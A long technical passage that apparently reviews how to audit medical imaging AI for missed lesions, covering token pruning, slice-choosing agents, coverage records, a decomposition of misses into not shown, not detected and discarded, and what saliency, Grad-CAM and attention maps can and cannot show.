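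A small lesion would probably change a slice too little to make the first stage keep that slice, although Liu and colleagues expect this stage to favour slices where the anatomy changes, including those where a lesion appears. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a slice has 512 × 512 pixels, each 0.7 mm wide. A 6 mm nodule covers about 58 pixels. Even if it turned them all from black to white, the average difference would rise by only 0.0002, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. A 30 mm mass would add about 0.0055. MedPruner would therefore keep a slice showing the nodule only if larger structures, such as the heart or the diaphragm, had changed enough by then.

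The share of tokens kept in the second stage depends heavily on the model. MedPruner kept about half of the tokens in Hulu-Med-7B, but only 2.5 to 5 percent in Google's MedGemma-1.5, where a few tokens attract nearly all the attention. Most of MedGemma-1.5's scores still held up, and its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 33 to 44 percent. This is weak evidence that the discarded tokens held nothing important, because even before pruning, the model's reports shared few words with the reference reports (a ROUGE-1 score of about 14 out of 100), so their quality had little room to fall.

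CARVE, which Yi and colleagues developed later, never drops a whole slice. It groups neighbouring slices that look alike and uses about three-quarters of its token budget for "anchor" tokens, spread across a few representative slices from each group. It uses the rest for "retrieved" tokens from anywhere in the volume. CARVE compares each token with those at the same position on the slices above and below, then picks the ones that differ most, spacing them out so that they do not all come from one spot. It blends each leftover token into the nearest anchor in its group, or drops it if that anchor is too far away.

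The search for local differences should suit small lesions because they appear on one slice and disappear a few slices later. But vessels and folds of bowel also appear and disappear between slices, so they compete with lesions for the same quarter of the budget.

Yi and colleagues tested CARVE and MedPruner on Hulu-Med-7B with roughly a fifth of the tokens. The model's reports retained 87 percent of their full-token quality with CARVE and 80 percent with MedPruner. (Liu and colleagues measured 99 percent for MedPruner on the same model, but with 54 percent of the tokens.) On two sets of questions about scans, CARVE retained 97 and 99 percent. Reports probably suffer more because they must cover findings anywhere in the scan, while a question usually concerns one thing.

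Neither group reports recall by lesion size, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the pruned models lost small lesions. The closest thing to evidence is one case that Yi and colleagues illustrate, a question about lymph nodes visible on adjacent slices. CARVE's retrieved tokens clustered on the nodes, and it was the only pruning method that led to the right answer. MedPruner used nearly its whole budget on a single slice. This is a single case chosen by the developers, so it illustrates how CARVE is meant to work but can't establish how often it works that way.

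Pruning also means that exposure has to be defined separately for each part of the system. A token that CARVE drops has already been through the encoder, so its patch was exposed to the encoder but not to the language model. Some information about the patch may still reach the language model through the tokens that are kept, because the encoder mixes information between patches of the same slice. But Hulu-Med-7B encodes each slice separately, so nothing from a slice that MedPruner drops can reach the language model. A useful record would mark each patch as kept, merged or dropped.

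### Agents that choose their own views

An agent that opens views one at a time receives only the views it requests. CT-Navigator starts with a question about the scan, along with a montage that combines 64 evenly spaced slices into one picture. It can then request any slice by number, including slices absent from the montage, and choose one of five display windows. It can also draw a box on a slice to get an enlarged copy of that area. After each result, the model either calls another tool or answers.

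The montage also leaves gaps. If the 60-year-old man's scan is 600 mm long, the 64 slices are 9.4 mm apart, and the chance that one of them cuts his 6 mm nodule is 64 percent. If none does, the nodule will reach CT-Navigator only if something else leads it to request a slice in between. Coverage also depends on the question. An agent asked about kidney stones has no reason to open the top of the lung, so low lung coverage would not be a fault in that case.

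Fu and colleagues trained the agent partly on the key slices, windows and boxes that ten junior radiologists picked for findings in existing reports. Four senior radiologists reviewed their work. The agent therefore learns from these examples to find the best view of a known abnormality, which is a different skill from searching a scan in which nobody has found anything yet.

CT-Navigator logs every step of written reasoning, every tool call with its settings, and every result. An investigator can use the slice numbers and box coordinates to reconstruct exactly which images the language model received. Some tools process more of the scan than the model does. For example, the nodule tool processes the chest CT in three dimensions and returns only the sizes of the nodules it keeps. An investigator therefore has to log each tool's input separately from the language model's input.

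*GAZE* (Alim, Alim and Chalcroft, 2026) describes a similar agent for brain MRI, with tools for zooming, cropping and adjusting contrast. The agent works on one 480 × 480 pixel image per case and does not choose slices. The model receives the entire image before its first tool call, so the log records only which parts it enlarged or adjusted. Tool use varied greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash made 11.8 calls per case, while Gemini 2.0 Flash used tools in only 8.2 percent of cases.

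After a zoom, crop, rotation or flip, a position in the new view no longer corresponds to the same position in the original. GAZE logs whether the model has reset the view, because without that record an investigator could place a view in the wrong part of the brain. GAZE also warns the model before the last turn if it has not reset the view.

### Making a coverage record

A coverage record combines these logs into one account of what a model received. The procedure has five steps.

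1. Log every view. For each one, store the series identifier, the slice number or position, the edges of any crop, any rotation or flip, the density range and the final size in pixels. If the system prunes tokens, store which ones it kept.
2. Map each view back to the voxels of the original scan. For an enlarged crop, divide the position in the view by the zoom factor and add the position of the crop's corner. The file header gives the voxel spacing and orientation needed to convert the result to millimetres.
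3. Take the union of the views, so that a voxel counts as exposed if it appears in at least one of them.
4. Intersect the union with a mask of each organ. The exposed share of the mask is the coverage of that organ.
5. List the uncovered volume of each organ in millilitres, with its location.

Suppose the man's right lung measures 2,800 mL and the misplaced cube left out the top 210 mL. The record would show 92.5 percent coverage of the right lung, with 210 mL uncovered at the top. A reader could tell from the location, but not from the reassuring percentage, that the nodule was in the missing part.

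For sampled slices, the percentage can instead make a lesion seem more likely to be missed than it is. Eight 1 mm slices cover only 5 percent of a block of liver 160 mm tall, but they have a 62 percent chance of passing through a 1 mL lesion in it. The record should also give the largest gap between slices, so that readers can calculate the chance for a lesion of any size.

The procedure needs an organ mask that the investigator can trust. If the investigator reuses the mask that the system used for cropping, the check will miss any errors in that mask. For example, a pleural nodule that the mask cut off would be counted as outside the lung, and measured lung coverage would still be 100 percent. Using a mask from a different program, widened by several millimetres into the chest wall, reduces this risk. Someone should also inspect the mask when the lungs are badly diseased, and check whether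 the organ runs into the edge of the scan.

This check also requires access to the inside of the system. A research group running open software can save the crop coordinates and token numbers with a few lines of code. Most hospitals buy closed products that return marks, scores or text, from which they can't recover the intermediate steps. A hospital can usually establish which series it sent, but not how the product cropped, shrank or sampled it.

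Regulation may improve access to some of this information. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Alim and colleagues designed GAZE's logs with that requirement in mind. A product could keep such a record without storing the coordinates of every view, so a hospital that wants to check coverage would have to ask for those coordinates in its contract.

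## Dividing missed findings into not shown, not detected and discarded

Even if an investigator knows that a lesion reached the model, they still have to find out why it is missing from the output. Lee and colleagues designed ReVision3D for this purpose. The program improves an AI reader of abdominal CT in rounds. In each round, it identifies the stage where the reader lost each missed lesion, and a language model then proposes a change to one stage. ReVision3D keeps the change only if the reader's score rises by more than the usual variation between training runs.

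Reference masks make this possible because software can use them to check whether a slice showed a lesion and whether a point the reader marked falls on one. Lee and colleagues accept a mark within 5 mm of the lesion's outline and count only lesions of at least 1 mL.

The reader is a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. It normally reads about 43 slices per patient, spaced 5 mm apart, one at a time, and marks each suspected lesion with a point. The software merges marks within 12 mm of each other into one candidate, then drops candidates that appear on too few slices.

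### Four yes-or-no questions for each lesion

The division rests on four questions about each lesion, answered with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *E*: Did at least one view expose the lesion?
- *Q*: Did the reader mark it on the deployed read, or on any of several repeat reads of the same views?
- *D*: Did the reader mark it on the deployed read, the one that counts?
- *K*: Did the mark survive the filters and reach the final output?

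Repeat reads can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A yes to any question implies a yes to all the questions above it. (To guarantee this, Lee and colleagues also count a lesion as exposed if any read hits it.) A missed lesion has *K* = 0, and for every lesion

1 − *K* = (1 − *E*) + (*E* − *Q*) + (*Q* − *D*) + (*D* − *K*).

The intermediate terms on the right cancel. For a missed lesion, exactly one bracket equals 1 and the others equal 0, so every miss has exactly one label. Averaging over all lesions gives

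miss rate = share not shown + share shown but never detected + share detected inconsistently + share detected, then discarded.

If the misplaced cube cut off the 60-year-old man's nodule, all four answers are 0 and the miss counts as not shown. If a detector marked the nodule but a filter removed the mark, *E*, *Q* and *D* are 1 and the miss counts as discarded. The identity covers only marks, so it has no term for a finding that a model recognises but omits from a written report.

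The identity holds for any system by definition. The measured shares are less certain, especially the split between "never detected" and "detected inconsistently", which depends on the number of repeat reads. If a reader finds a particular lesion on one read in ten, the deployed read and eight repeats will all miss it 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹), and in those cases the lesion will count as never detected.

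Lee and colleagues used eight repeats on their training patients but none on the development and test patients. Without repeats, *Q* equals *D*, so the inconsistent share is counted as never detected. In the figures below, "never detected" therefore means that the reader did not mark the lesion on any slice in a single pass through the scan.

Results from the training patients suggest that repeated readings would have mattered. One version of the reader read individual slices eight times each. Among the slices with lesions, it hit the lesions every time on 24 percent and never on 39 percent, and its results varied on the other 37 percent. A lesion usually appears on several slices, so these percentages do not convert directly into shares of lesions.

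### Where the reader lost liver lesions

The 20 development patients had 60 liver lesions. With false positives limited to 0.5 per patient, the reader kept 27 lesions (0.45), discarded 8 (0.13) and did not detect 25 (0.42). None counted as not shown, because slices 5 mm apart pass within 2.5 mm of every point in the liver. A perfect filter could have raised recall only to 0.58, because the reader had not marked the other 25 lesions.

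Lee and colleagues had found the same limit in experiments on training the reader. Rewarding it for correct marks and choosing its training examples more carefully raised recall from 17 to 42 percent at an average of one false positive per four patients, but the share of lesions it could find at any setting stayed at 57 to 58 percent.

In all of these experiments, the image encoder was frozen, so training changed only the language side of the model. Lee and colleagues then trained the encoder as well, using adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to an existing network. One version had adapters in 4 of the encoder's 24 blocks, and another had them in all 24. The counts below are calculated from the published shares.

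| Patients | Image encoder | Never detected | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development (60 lesions) | Frozen | 25 | 8 | 27 |
| Development | Adapters in 4 blocks | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Development | Adapters in 24 blocks | 15 | 3 | 42 |
| Test (111 lesions) | Frozen | 52 | 38 | 21 |
| Test | Adapters in 24 blocks | 11 | 12 | 88 |

With adapters in 4 blocks, the reader marked seven more development lesions than before, but the filter discarded four more, so the output gained only three. Anyone looking at recall alone would have seen little benefit from changing the encoder. With adapters in 24 blocks, the reader missed fewer lesions and the filter discarded fewer. That version also used larger images and a second pass through the training data, among other differences, so the number of blocks does not account for the whole improvement.

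The frozen reader discarded a much larger share of lesions on the test patients (34 percent) than on the development patients (13 percent). The filter may explain part of the difference, because it counts slices and an operator can adjust it only in whole steps. On the test patients, the frozen reader made no false marks at the chosen setting, and the next looser setting that would have found more lesions evidently exceeded the limit of half a false mark per patient. A filter with finer steps might have kept some of the 38 discarded lesions.

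On the test patients, the 24-block version kept 67 more lesions than the frozen one. The never-detected group shrank by 41 and the discarded group by 26. Lee and colleagues got the second reduction without changing the filter. If the reader recognises a lesion on three slices instead of one, the lesion will pass a filter that counts slices, so a lesion can be discarded because the reader recognised it only weakly. This is one reason to heed their warning that the division can guide where to intervene but does not establish why lesions were missed.

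For kidney tumours, the filter discarded nothing in the development patients, and the number of tumours never detected fell from 20 of 44 to 13 with 4 blocks and to 6 with 24 blocks. The agreement between organs makes it more likely that the encoder was the main obstacle.

The size of the effect is much less certain. If the 60 development lesions were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the never-detected share of 0.42 would run from about 0.30 to 0.54. The actual interval is wider because several lesions often come from the same patient. Lee and colleagues also trained the 24-block version a second time from a different random starting point. Average recall on the liver test patients, across four false-positive limits from a quarter to two per patient, was 0.71 in the first run and 0.54 in the second, compared with 0.28 for the frozen encoder.

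### Whether better coverage would have found the lesions

Testing a reader on slices every 5 mm can't show much about the effect of lack of exposure, so Lee and colleagues gave thirteen general-purpose VLMs only eight evenly spaced slices of each test patient's liver. Those slices still exposed all 111 lesions under the 5 mm rule, but the models found between 5 and 36 percent of them.

The 5 mm allowance is generous for small lesions. Studies of human readers make similar allowances. For example, Mondal and colleagues counted a reader as looking at a liver metastasis if their gaze fell within 40 pixels and two slices of it. To deal with the weakness, Lee and colleagues used the masks to choose slices that passed through every lesion, and ran the models again. The table gives recall for six of the thirteen models.

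| Model | Liver, even slices | Liver, chosen slices | Kidney, even slices | Kidney, chosen slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 38% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 43% | 70% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 35% | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 12% | 31% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 13% | 26% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Even with slices chosen to pass through every liver lesion, no model found more than 43 percent of the lesions. GPT-6 Astra reached that figure and improved the most, by 11 percentage points. If poor coverage had been the main problem, these slices should have let the models find most of the lesions they had missed.

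Lesion size mattered far more. On the evenly spaced slices, no model found more than 7 of the 52 liver lesions between 1 and 5 mL, while ten of the thirteen models found more than half of the liver lesions above 100 mL.

Kidney tumours are larger and stand out better than the liver lesions, and choosing better slices helped some models considerably, with Qwen3.8-27B gaining 20 points. The finding that evenly spaced slices showed every lesion applies only to the liver, so some of the kidney gains may come from tumours those slices missed. Better slices seem to help most when the model can recognise a tumour that is clearly shown.

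Lee and colleagues' own reader also found more lesions when it read more slices. A version with a frozen encoder found 27 percent of the liver lesions on eight evenly spaced slices, 37 percent on slices chosen with the masks, and 45 percent on all slices. Of the 52 lesions of 1 to 5 mL, it found 4 on eight slices and 15 on all slices.

All of those lesions already counted as exposed on the eight slices, so the identity would attribute none of the misses to lack of exposure. Reading every slice gave the reader cross-sections through the middle of each lesion and several chances to detect it. The reader also saw the slices one at a time instead of eight together. Because the experiment changed all of these at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

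When Gemini 3.8 Flash read every slice, its liver recall depended on the filter applied to its findings. Recall was 34 percent when the filter required a finding on at least three slices, and 68 percent, with 1.26 false positives per patient, when it required two. Recall on eight slices was 36 percent, so under the stricter filter the model appeared to gain nothing from reading every slice.

Gemini must therefore have marked at least 68 percent of the lesions. The stricter filter discarded at least 34 percent of all lesions after Gemini had marked them, and at most 32 percent were never detected. Lee and colleagues conclude that recognition is the main limit on the general models. That fits Gemini only if recognition includes telling lesions from lookalikes, because its false marks made the strict filter necessary.

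### A similar count on brain scans

Duan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Its Own Misses Teach an MLLM to Find Small Brain Metastases?*, divided misses in much the same way on brain MRI. They started from the same small VLM and counted metastases down to 0.1 mL, about 6 mm across. Their program, LANTERN, assigns each miss the first of four causes that applies:

1. The lesion was "not seen" if no slice given to the model cut it.
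2. It was "rejected" if the model reported it but the software ranked the report too low.
3. It was "inconsistent" if another copy of the model, trained from a different random start, found it.
4. Otherwise it was "not recognized".

The definition of "not seen" has no 5 mm allowance, so a slice that passes just outside a lesion does not count as showing it. Even so, the share of lesions not seen was zero in the 129 test scans, both before and after LANTERN's 15 rounds of changes. The original system read slices 5 mm apart, and a round lesion of 0.1 mL is slightly taller than that, so a lesion of that size can fall between slices only if it is flattened.

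At one false positive per scan, the original system missed about 100 of 396 metastases. It did not recognize 82 of them and was inconsistent on 18. After the 15 rounds, it missed 25. It did not recognize 18 of these, was inconsistent on about 5 and rejected about 2.

One of Duan and colleagues' most valuable changes was to read slices 2 mm apart instead of 5 mm. Returning the final system to 5 mm slices lowered its average recall from 0.921 to 0.868 on the test scans, and from 0.865 to 0.781 on scans from another institution. On the test scans, the original 5 mm slices had already passed through every lesion that counted, so the extra slices improved detection without exposing any new lesions. A similar gain elsewhere would not prove that the original slices had missed anything.

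They also found that their count had mislabelled some misses. In round 12, the language model directing the changes examined 50 missed lesions and found that the reader had placed a point within 5 mm of 19 of them. The merging step had combined those points with marks on neighbouring structures, which left the merged candidates too far from the lesions to count as matches. Without a matching candidate, LANTERN could not label a lesion "rejected", so it presumably labelled most such misses "not recognized". Halving the merging distance to 6 mm improved the system without retraining. Lee and colleagues avoid this error because they check the marks on each slice before merging them.

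Duan and colleagues tested whether knowing the causes was useful by repeating the 15 rounds with a version of the program that received only overall scores. LANTERN took 8 rounds to reach the level this version reached in 15. However, they ran each version only once, and the score-only version lacked the validation labels as well as the four counts. Lee and colleagues have no comparable test, because they wrote their rule for choosing which stage to change after running their experiments.

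### Other attempts to separate looking from recognising

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports a test of whether models answer questions about medical images better when given the correct region, as they should if choosing the region is their main difficulty. When the images were cropped to the correct box, accuracy on closed questions was 0.9 to 18 percentage points lower than with the full image. The crop probably removed surroundings that the models needed, so the test shows that cropping is a poor way to direct a model's attention. It doesn't show whether the models would have recognised the target if it had been presented better.

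*CheXpercept* (2026) splits the perception of chest X-rays into a sequence of stages. Scores stayed low even when the test removed the effect of mistakes at earlier stages. This agrees with the liver results, though the test covers only lesions that existing software can outline reliably.

Experiments on whether giving a model more slices improves its results have had mixed results. In *MedScribe* (2026), MedGemma and Gemini classified chest CT findings better with more slices and did best with 128, the largest number tried. Glöckler and Ropinski got better results from 30 selected slices than from all 240. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), no model had a higher average score with a montage of 20 slices than with three slices at right angles, but the questions were about spatial relations, not missed lesions.

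Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A classifier needs only one good view of a disease, and extra slices raise its chances of finding one. For a system that evaluates each slice separately, like Glöckler and Ropinski's, extra slices also bring false alarms. Tiling slices into a montage produces an unfamiliar kind of image, which particularly reduced one medical model's performance.

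Pathology provides the best evidence that finding the region can be the main problem. *PathNavigate* (2026) describes an agent that searches digital images of whole tissue slides, which are so large that other systems shrink them to a small view before answering. The agent improved most on questions that depend on locating invasive tumour, and the paper identifies getting evidence to the model as the main bottleneck. Gains were limited on questions that depend on diffuse patterns or on information from a different stain.

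Agents for CT could face the same problem, but existing results do not show whether they do. Fu and colleagues trained a general VLM to navigate scans and use tools, which raised its accuracy on their own set of CT questions from 46 to 79.5 percent. The training taught the model to choose views and interpret them at the same time, so the result does not show how much each skill contributed. To find out, they could give the original and trained models the same views and compare their answers.

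### What "never detected" can include

A model may fail to report a lesion even though its internal calculations distinguish the image from a normal one. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked for this in two vision-language models that reported no pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in any of 432 positive chest X-rays. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell whether a pneumothorax was present from each model's internal values just before it answered.

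The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On X-rays where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the probe reached 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, although both models had answered no to every image. The probe reached 0.85 for Lingshu, a related model that found 86 percent of the same cases.

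Some of that signal may come from chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. On an older set of X-rays, the probe's AUC for the two failing models was only 0.55 and 0.61, and it fell below 0.5 when Kale and Bajwa left out positive images with a visible drain. They rely on the outlined set as cleaner evidence, but an outline proves only that the pneumothorax is there, and there could still be a drain beside it. They also note that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, only that it is available.

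Still, the result helps developers choose a repair. If a model has encoded the finding, they might recover it by changing how the model produces its answer. Otherwise, they need a better encoder or a better image. *MedProb* (2026) concludes that the models it tested had not encoded certain distinctions, such as whether a lesion had a ring-shaped bright edge, because both ordinary prompting and a probe failed on those questions. That is plausible, but a linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

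ReVision3D's identity puts both situations in the same category. A probe could divide the category further, but it needs many labelled examples and access to the model's internal values.

The identity requires a reference mask for every lesion, and a new patient's scan has none. A hospital can therefore use it to audit a system on old scans, but not to tell during a reading whether the system has missed something. Errors in the masks also affect the audit. A lesion that the expert overlooked never counts as a miss, and the system's correct mark on it counts as a false positive.

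The same steps do work for a single known miss. Once a radiologist has outlined the man's nodule, an investigator with access to the system can check whether the nodule was inside the cube, look for a mark that a filter removed, and run the model several more times on the same input. The investigator can then classify the miss as not shown, not detected or discarded. The audit's averages aren't enough to classify it, because even if a system never detected three-quarters of the lesions it missed, this nodule may be one that it detected and then discarded.

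## What attention maps and saliency maps measure

Saliency maps are the most common way to explain an AI system's answer in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists. The software overlays a heatmap on the scan, usually with warm colours for high values and dark or blue for low ones. If the system misses a lesion, a radiologist may see that the map is dark there and conclude that the system never examined that spot.

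Whether a map can show that an AI system did not examine part of a scan depends on the formula used to compute the map. A saliency map scores each region by its contribution to one particular output. An attention map shows the weights that a transformer gives to each visual token when it computes its output. The two can look alike, and so can saliency maps from quite different calculations.

### Plain gradients

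Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model simple enough to read directly. If the score for a disease is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

then the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for small changes to one particular image it behaves approximately like one. The weights of that approximation are the gradients ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the change in the score per unit of change in pixel *i* with every other pixel held fixed. Software can compute all of them in one backward pass through the network. The map shows their size without the sign:

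*M*ᵢ = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

In a gradient-based saliency map, the value at each pixel shows how much a slight change to that pixel would change the system's score. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* that such a map does not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that contradict it.

The effect of a slight change on the score can also differ greatly from the effect of the whole finding. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single pixel. The score equals the pixel's value up to 1, then stays at 1 for higher values. At a pixel value of 2, the gradient is zero, so the map is blank, even though the pixel alone raised the score from 0 to 1. The same could happen on a scan with a finding so obvious that the score has reached its maximum.

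### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x*′ that has nothing in it, such as a black picture. The software fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps, computes the gradients at each step, and averages them. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

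IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*.

In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. With many pixels, the values always add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come close enough, and they recommend checking the sum.

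A high positive value means that bringing in the pixel raised the score, and a negative value means that it lowered the score. A value near zero can mean that the pixel had little effect on the score, or that it is nearly the same in the baseline, since the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value.

A saliency map that multiplies gradients by each voxel's difference from a baseline can mislead on CT. NV-Reason-CT divides densities by 1000, so an image of zeros represents water, not air. On that scale, a solid nodule of 40 HU has a value of 0.04, and the surrounding lung, at perhaps −850 HU, has a value of −0.85. With a baseline of zeros, the formula would multiply the gradients in the nodule by 0.04 and those in the lung by −0.85. The nodule could then look much fainter than healthy lung even if the model's score depended on the nodule. A baseline of air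 would solve this for the nodule, but it would give values near zero to air itself, including the free air around a collapsed lung.

Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. It gave positive values to the edges of the lesions and negative values to their interiors, and they took this as a sign that the network relied on the boundary. A display that showed only positive values would have left the middle of each lesion blank.

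### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where a certain pattern appears. In later layers the grids become coarser and the patterns more complex. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) build their heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where the grids are 14 × 14 cells in some of the networks they used.

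1. Choose one output *y*, such as the score for "nodule" before the network converts it to a probability.
2. Compute the gradient of *y* with respect to every cell of every feature map *A*ᵏ.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of each feature map to get one weight per map, *α*ₖ.
4. In each cell, add up the feature maps multiplied by their weights, and replace any negative total with zero. Networks use the same replacement internally, under the name ReLU.

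The formula for cell (*i*, *j*) is therefore

*L*ᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ).

The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and colours them. A high value means the cell contains patterns that, averaged over the image, raise the score. A zero means the patterns are absent, cancel out, or lower the score.

An invented example with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells shows how much that last possibility can hide. The first map responds to compact round shapes and the second to branching tubes. The network averages each map and computes

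*y* = 4 × mean(*A*¹) − 8 × mean(*A*²).

Each cell contributes a quarter of the mean, so the gradient is 4/4 = 1 in every cell of the first map and −8/4 = −2 in every cell of the second. These are also the weights, *α*₁ = 1 and *α*₂ = −2. The 60-year-old man's nodule is in the top left cell, where the network responded to a round shape but more strongly to a vessel.

| Cell | *A*¹ (round shape) | *A*² (vessel) | *A*¹ − 2*A*² | On the heatmap |
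|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (nodule) | 2 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cells add up to a score of −2, which converts to a probability of 12 percent, so the answer is "no nodule". Without the −4 from the top left cell, the score would have been +2 and the probability 88 percent. The network processed the nodule but scored it as a vessel, which caused the wrong answer. On the heatmap, the top left cell is as blank as the top right cell, where neither pattern appeared. The two bottom cells are bright red because they have the highest value on the map, even though the answer was "no nodule".

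In a network that ends with averaging followed by a single layer, Grad-CAM's final ReLU causes all the loss of information. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that, for such a network, the map before the ReLU reflects exactly how much each cell contributes to the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to some other category. That reasoning works for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a vessel-like response to a nodule is evidence about the nodule. They also describe how to recover this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, the reversed map has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere. Anyone using Grad-CAM to investigate a miss should make both maps.

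The averaging in step 3 also distorts the heatmap in networks that give each cell its own weight. Suppose one feature map has a value of 2 in both top cells, and the gradient is 4 in the left one, −4 in the right one and 0 in the bottom cells. The average gradient is zero, so the heatmap is blank, although the top cells contributed +8 and −8 to the score. If the gradient in the right cell were 0 instead, the average would be 1, and both top cells would look equally bright although only the left one affected the score.

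Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. For networks whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one final layer, they prove that the map highlights only locations the network used.

### Raw attention

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. Each of its layers updates every token with a mixture of information from other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the update of token *i* as

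*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ).

Here *f*(*x*ⱼ) is a transformed copy of token *j*'s content, and *a*ᵢⱼ is its attention weight. The network computes the weights by comparing a vector from token *i* with a vector from each other token and scaling the results to be positive and sum to 1. An attention map for one word of a report shows the *a*ᵢⱼ for all the visual tokens, often averaged over several "heads" that run this calculation in parallel.

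A high value on an attention map means that the visual token had a large share in the mixture at that layer. The weight doesn't reflect the length of the token's content vector, which also affects how much the token adds. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a content vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. Another with a weight of 0.1 and a content vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5, about eight times as long, but looks much darker on the map. In the language model BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker separating two passages received very large weights but contributed little because its vectors were short.

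Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 gave high attention weights to the same irrelevant image patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Removing those patches hardly affected its performance. Because the weights must add up to 1, giving weight to these patches leaves less for the rest of the image.

A bright patch on an attention map may not represent what the image shows at that location. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, examined large image encoders and found that about 2 percent of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times longer than the others, mostly in plain background. These tokens held less information about their position and pixels than ordinary tokens, but more about the image as a whole. A simple classifier could identify the type of aircraft in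 a photograph 79 percent of the time from one of these tokens, compared with 17 percent from one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. On a CT scan, the air around the patient would be a likely place for this, so an attention map could be bright outside the body while the information stored there came from the lungs.

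*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) trains image encoders with a few spare tokens, called registers, to use for storage. This removes the unusually long vectors that distort attention maps. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar result without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create those vectors.

### Attention rollout

Attention mixes the tokens again at every layer, so by the last layer a token contains information from many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer adds its mixture to the token it already had, and rollout represents this by giving half the weight to the token itself. If *W* is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over the heads, and *I* is the table in which every token keeps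 only itself, the adjusted table is

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*.

The rollout is the product of all the layers' tables, *R* = *A*ₗ × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁, where *l* is the number of layers.

Suppose a network has two layers and computes its answer from a summary token. In the first layer, the patch next to a nodule takes 80 percent of its mixture from the nodule's patch, and the summary token takes all of its mixture from itself. In the second layer, the summary token takes all of its mixture from the neighbouring patch. The raw weight from the summary token to the nodule's patch is zero in both layers, but information from the nodule has reached the summary token through the neighbouring patch. Rollout gives the nodule 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 of the total.

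Rollout measures how strongly chains of attention connect a patch to the output, so a low value means that the chains are few or weak. Abnar and Zuidema measured each word's importance in a small language model by blanking it out. Rollout from the last layer had a correlation of 0.71 with these measurements, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. But in another model, neither rollout nor raw attention agreed much with a gradient-based measure of importance.

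Rollout still ignores the content vectors and all the calculations between attention layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximation of the flow of information, not as the actual course of the network's internal values. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that a scan's rollout map is also the same for every diagnosis. A classifier that scores a scan for both a nodule and fluid around the lung would have one map for both.

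Abnar and Zuidema caution that rollout is biased towards the start of the sequence in language models where later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. If a VLM receives CT slices from top to bottom, an uncorrected rollout map would tend to be biased towards the top of the scan.

### The argument from a cold region

"This region is cold, so the model did not examine it" sounds like a single step, but it needs several premises:

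1. The region is dark on the map.
2. A dark region has a value near zero.
3. A region with a value near zero did not affect the mapped output.
4. The mapped output is the one in which the missed finding should have appeared.
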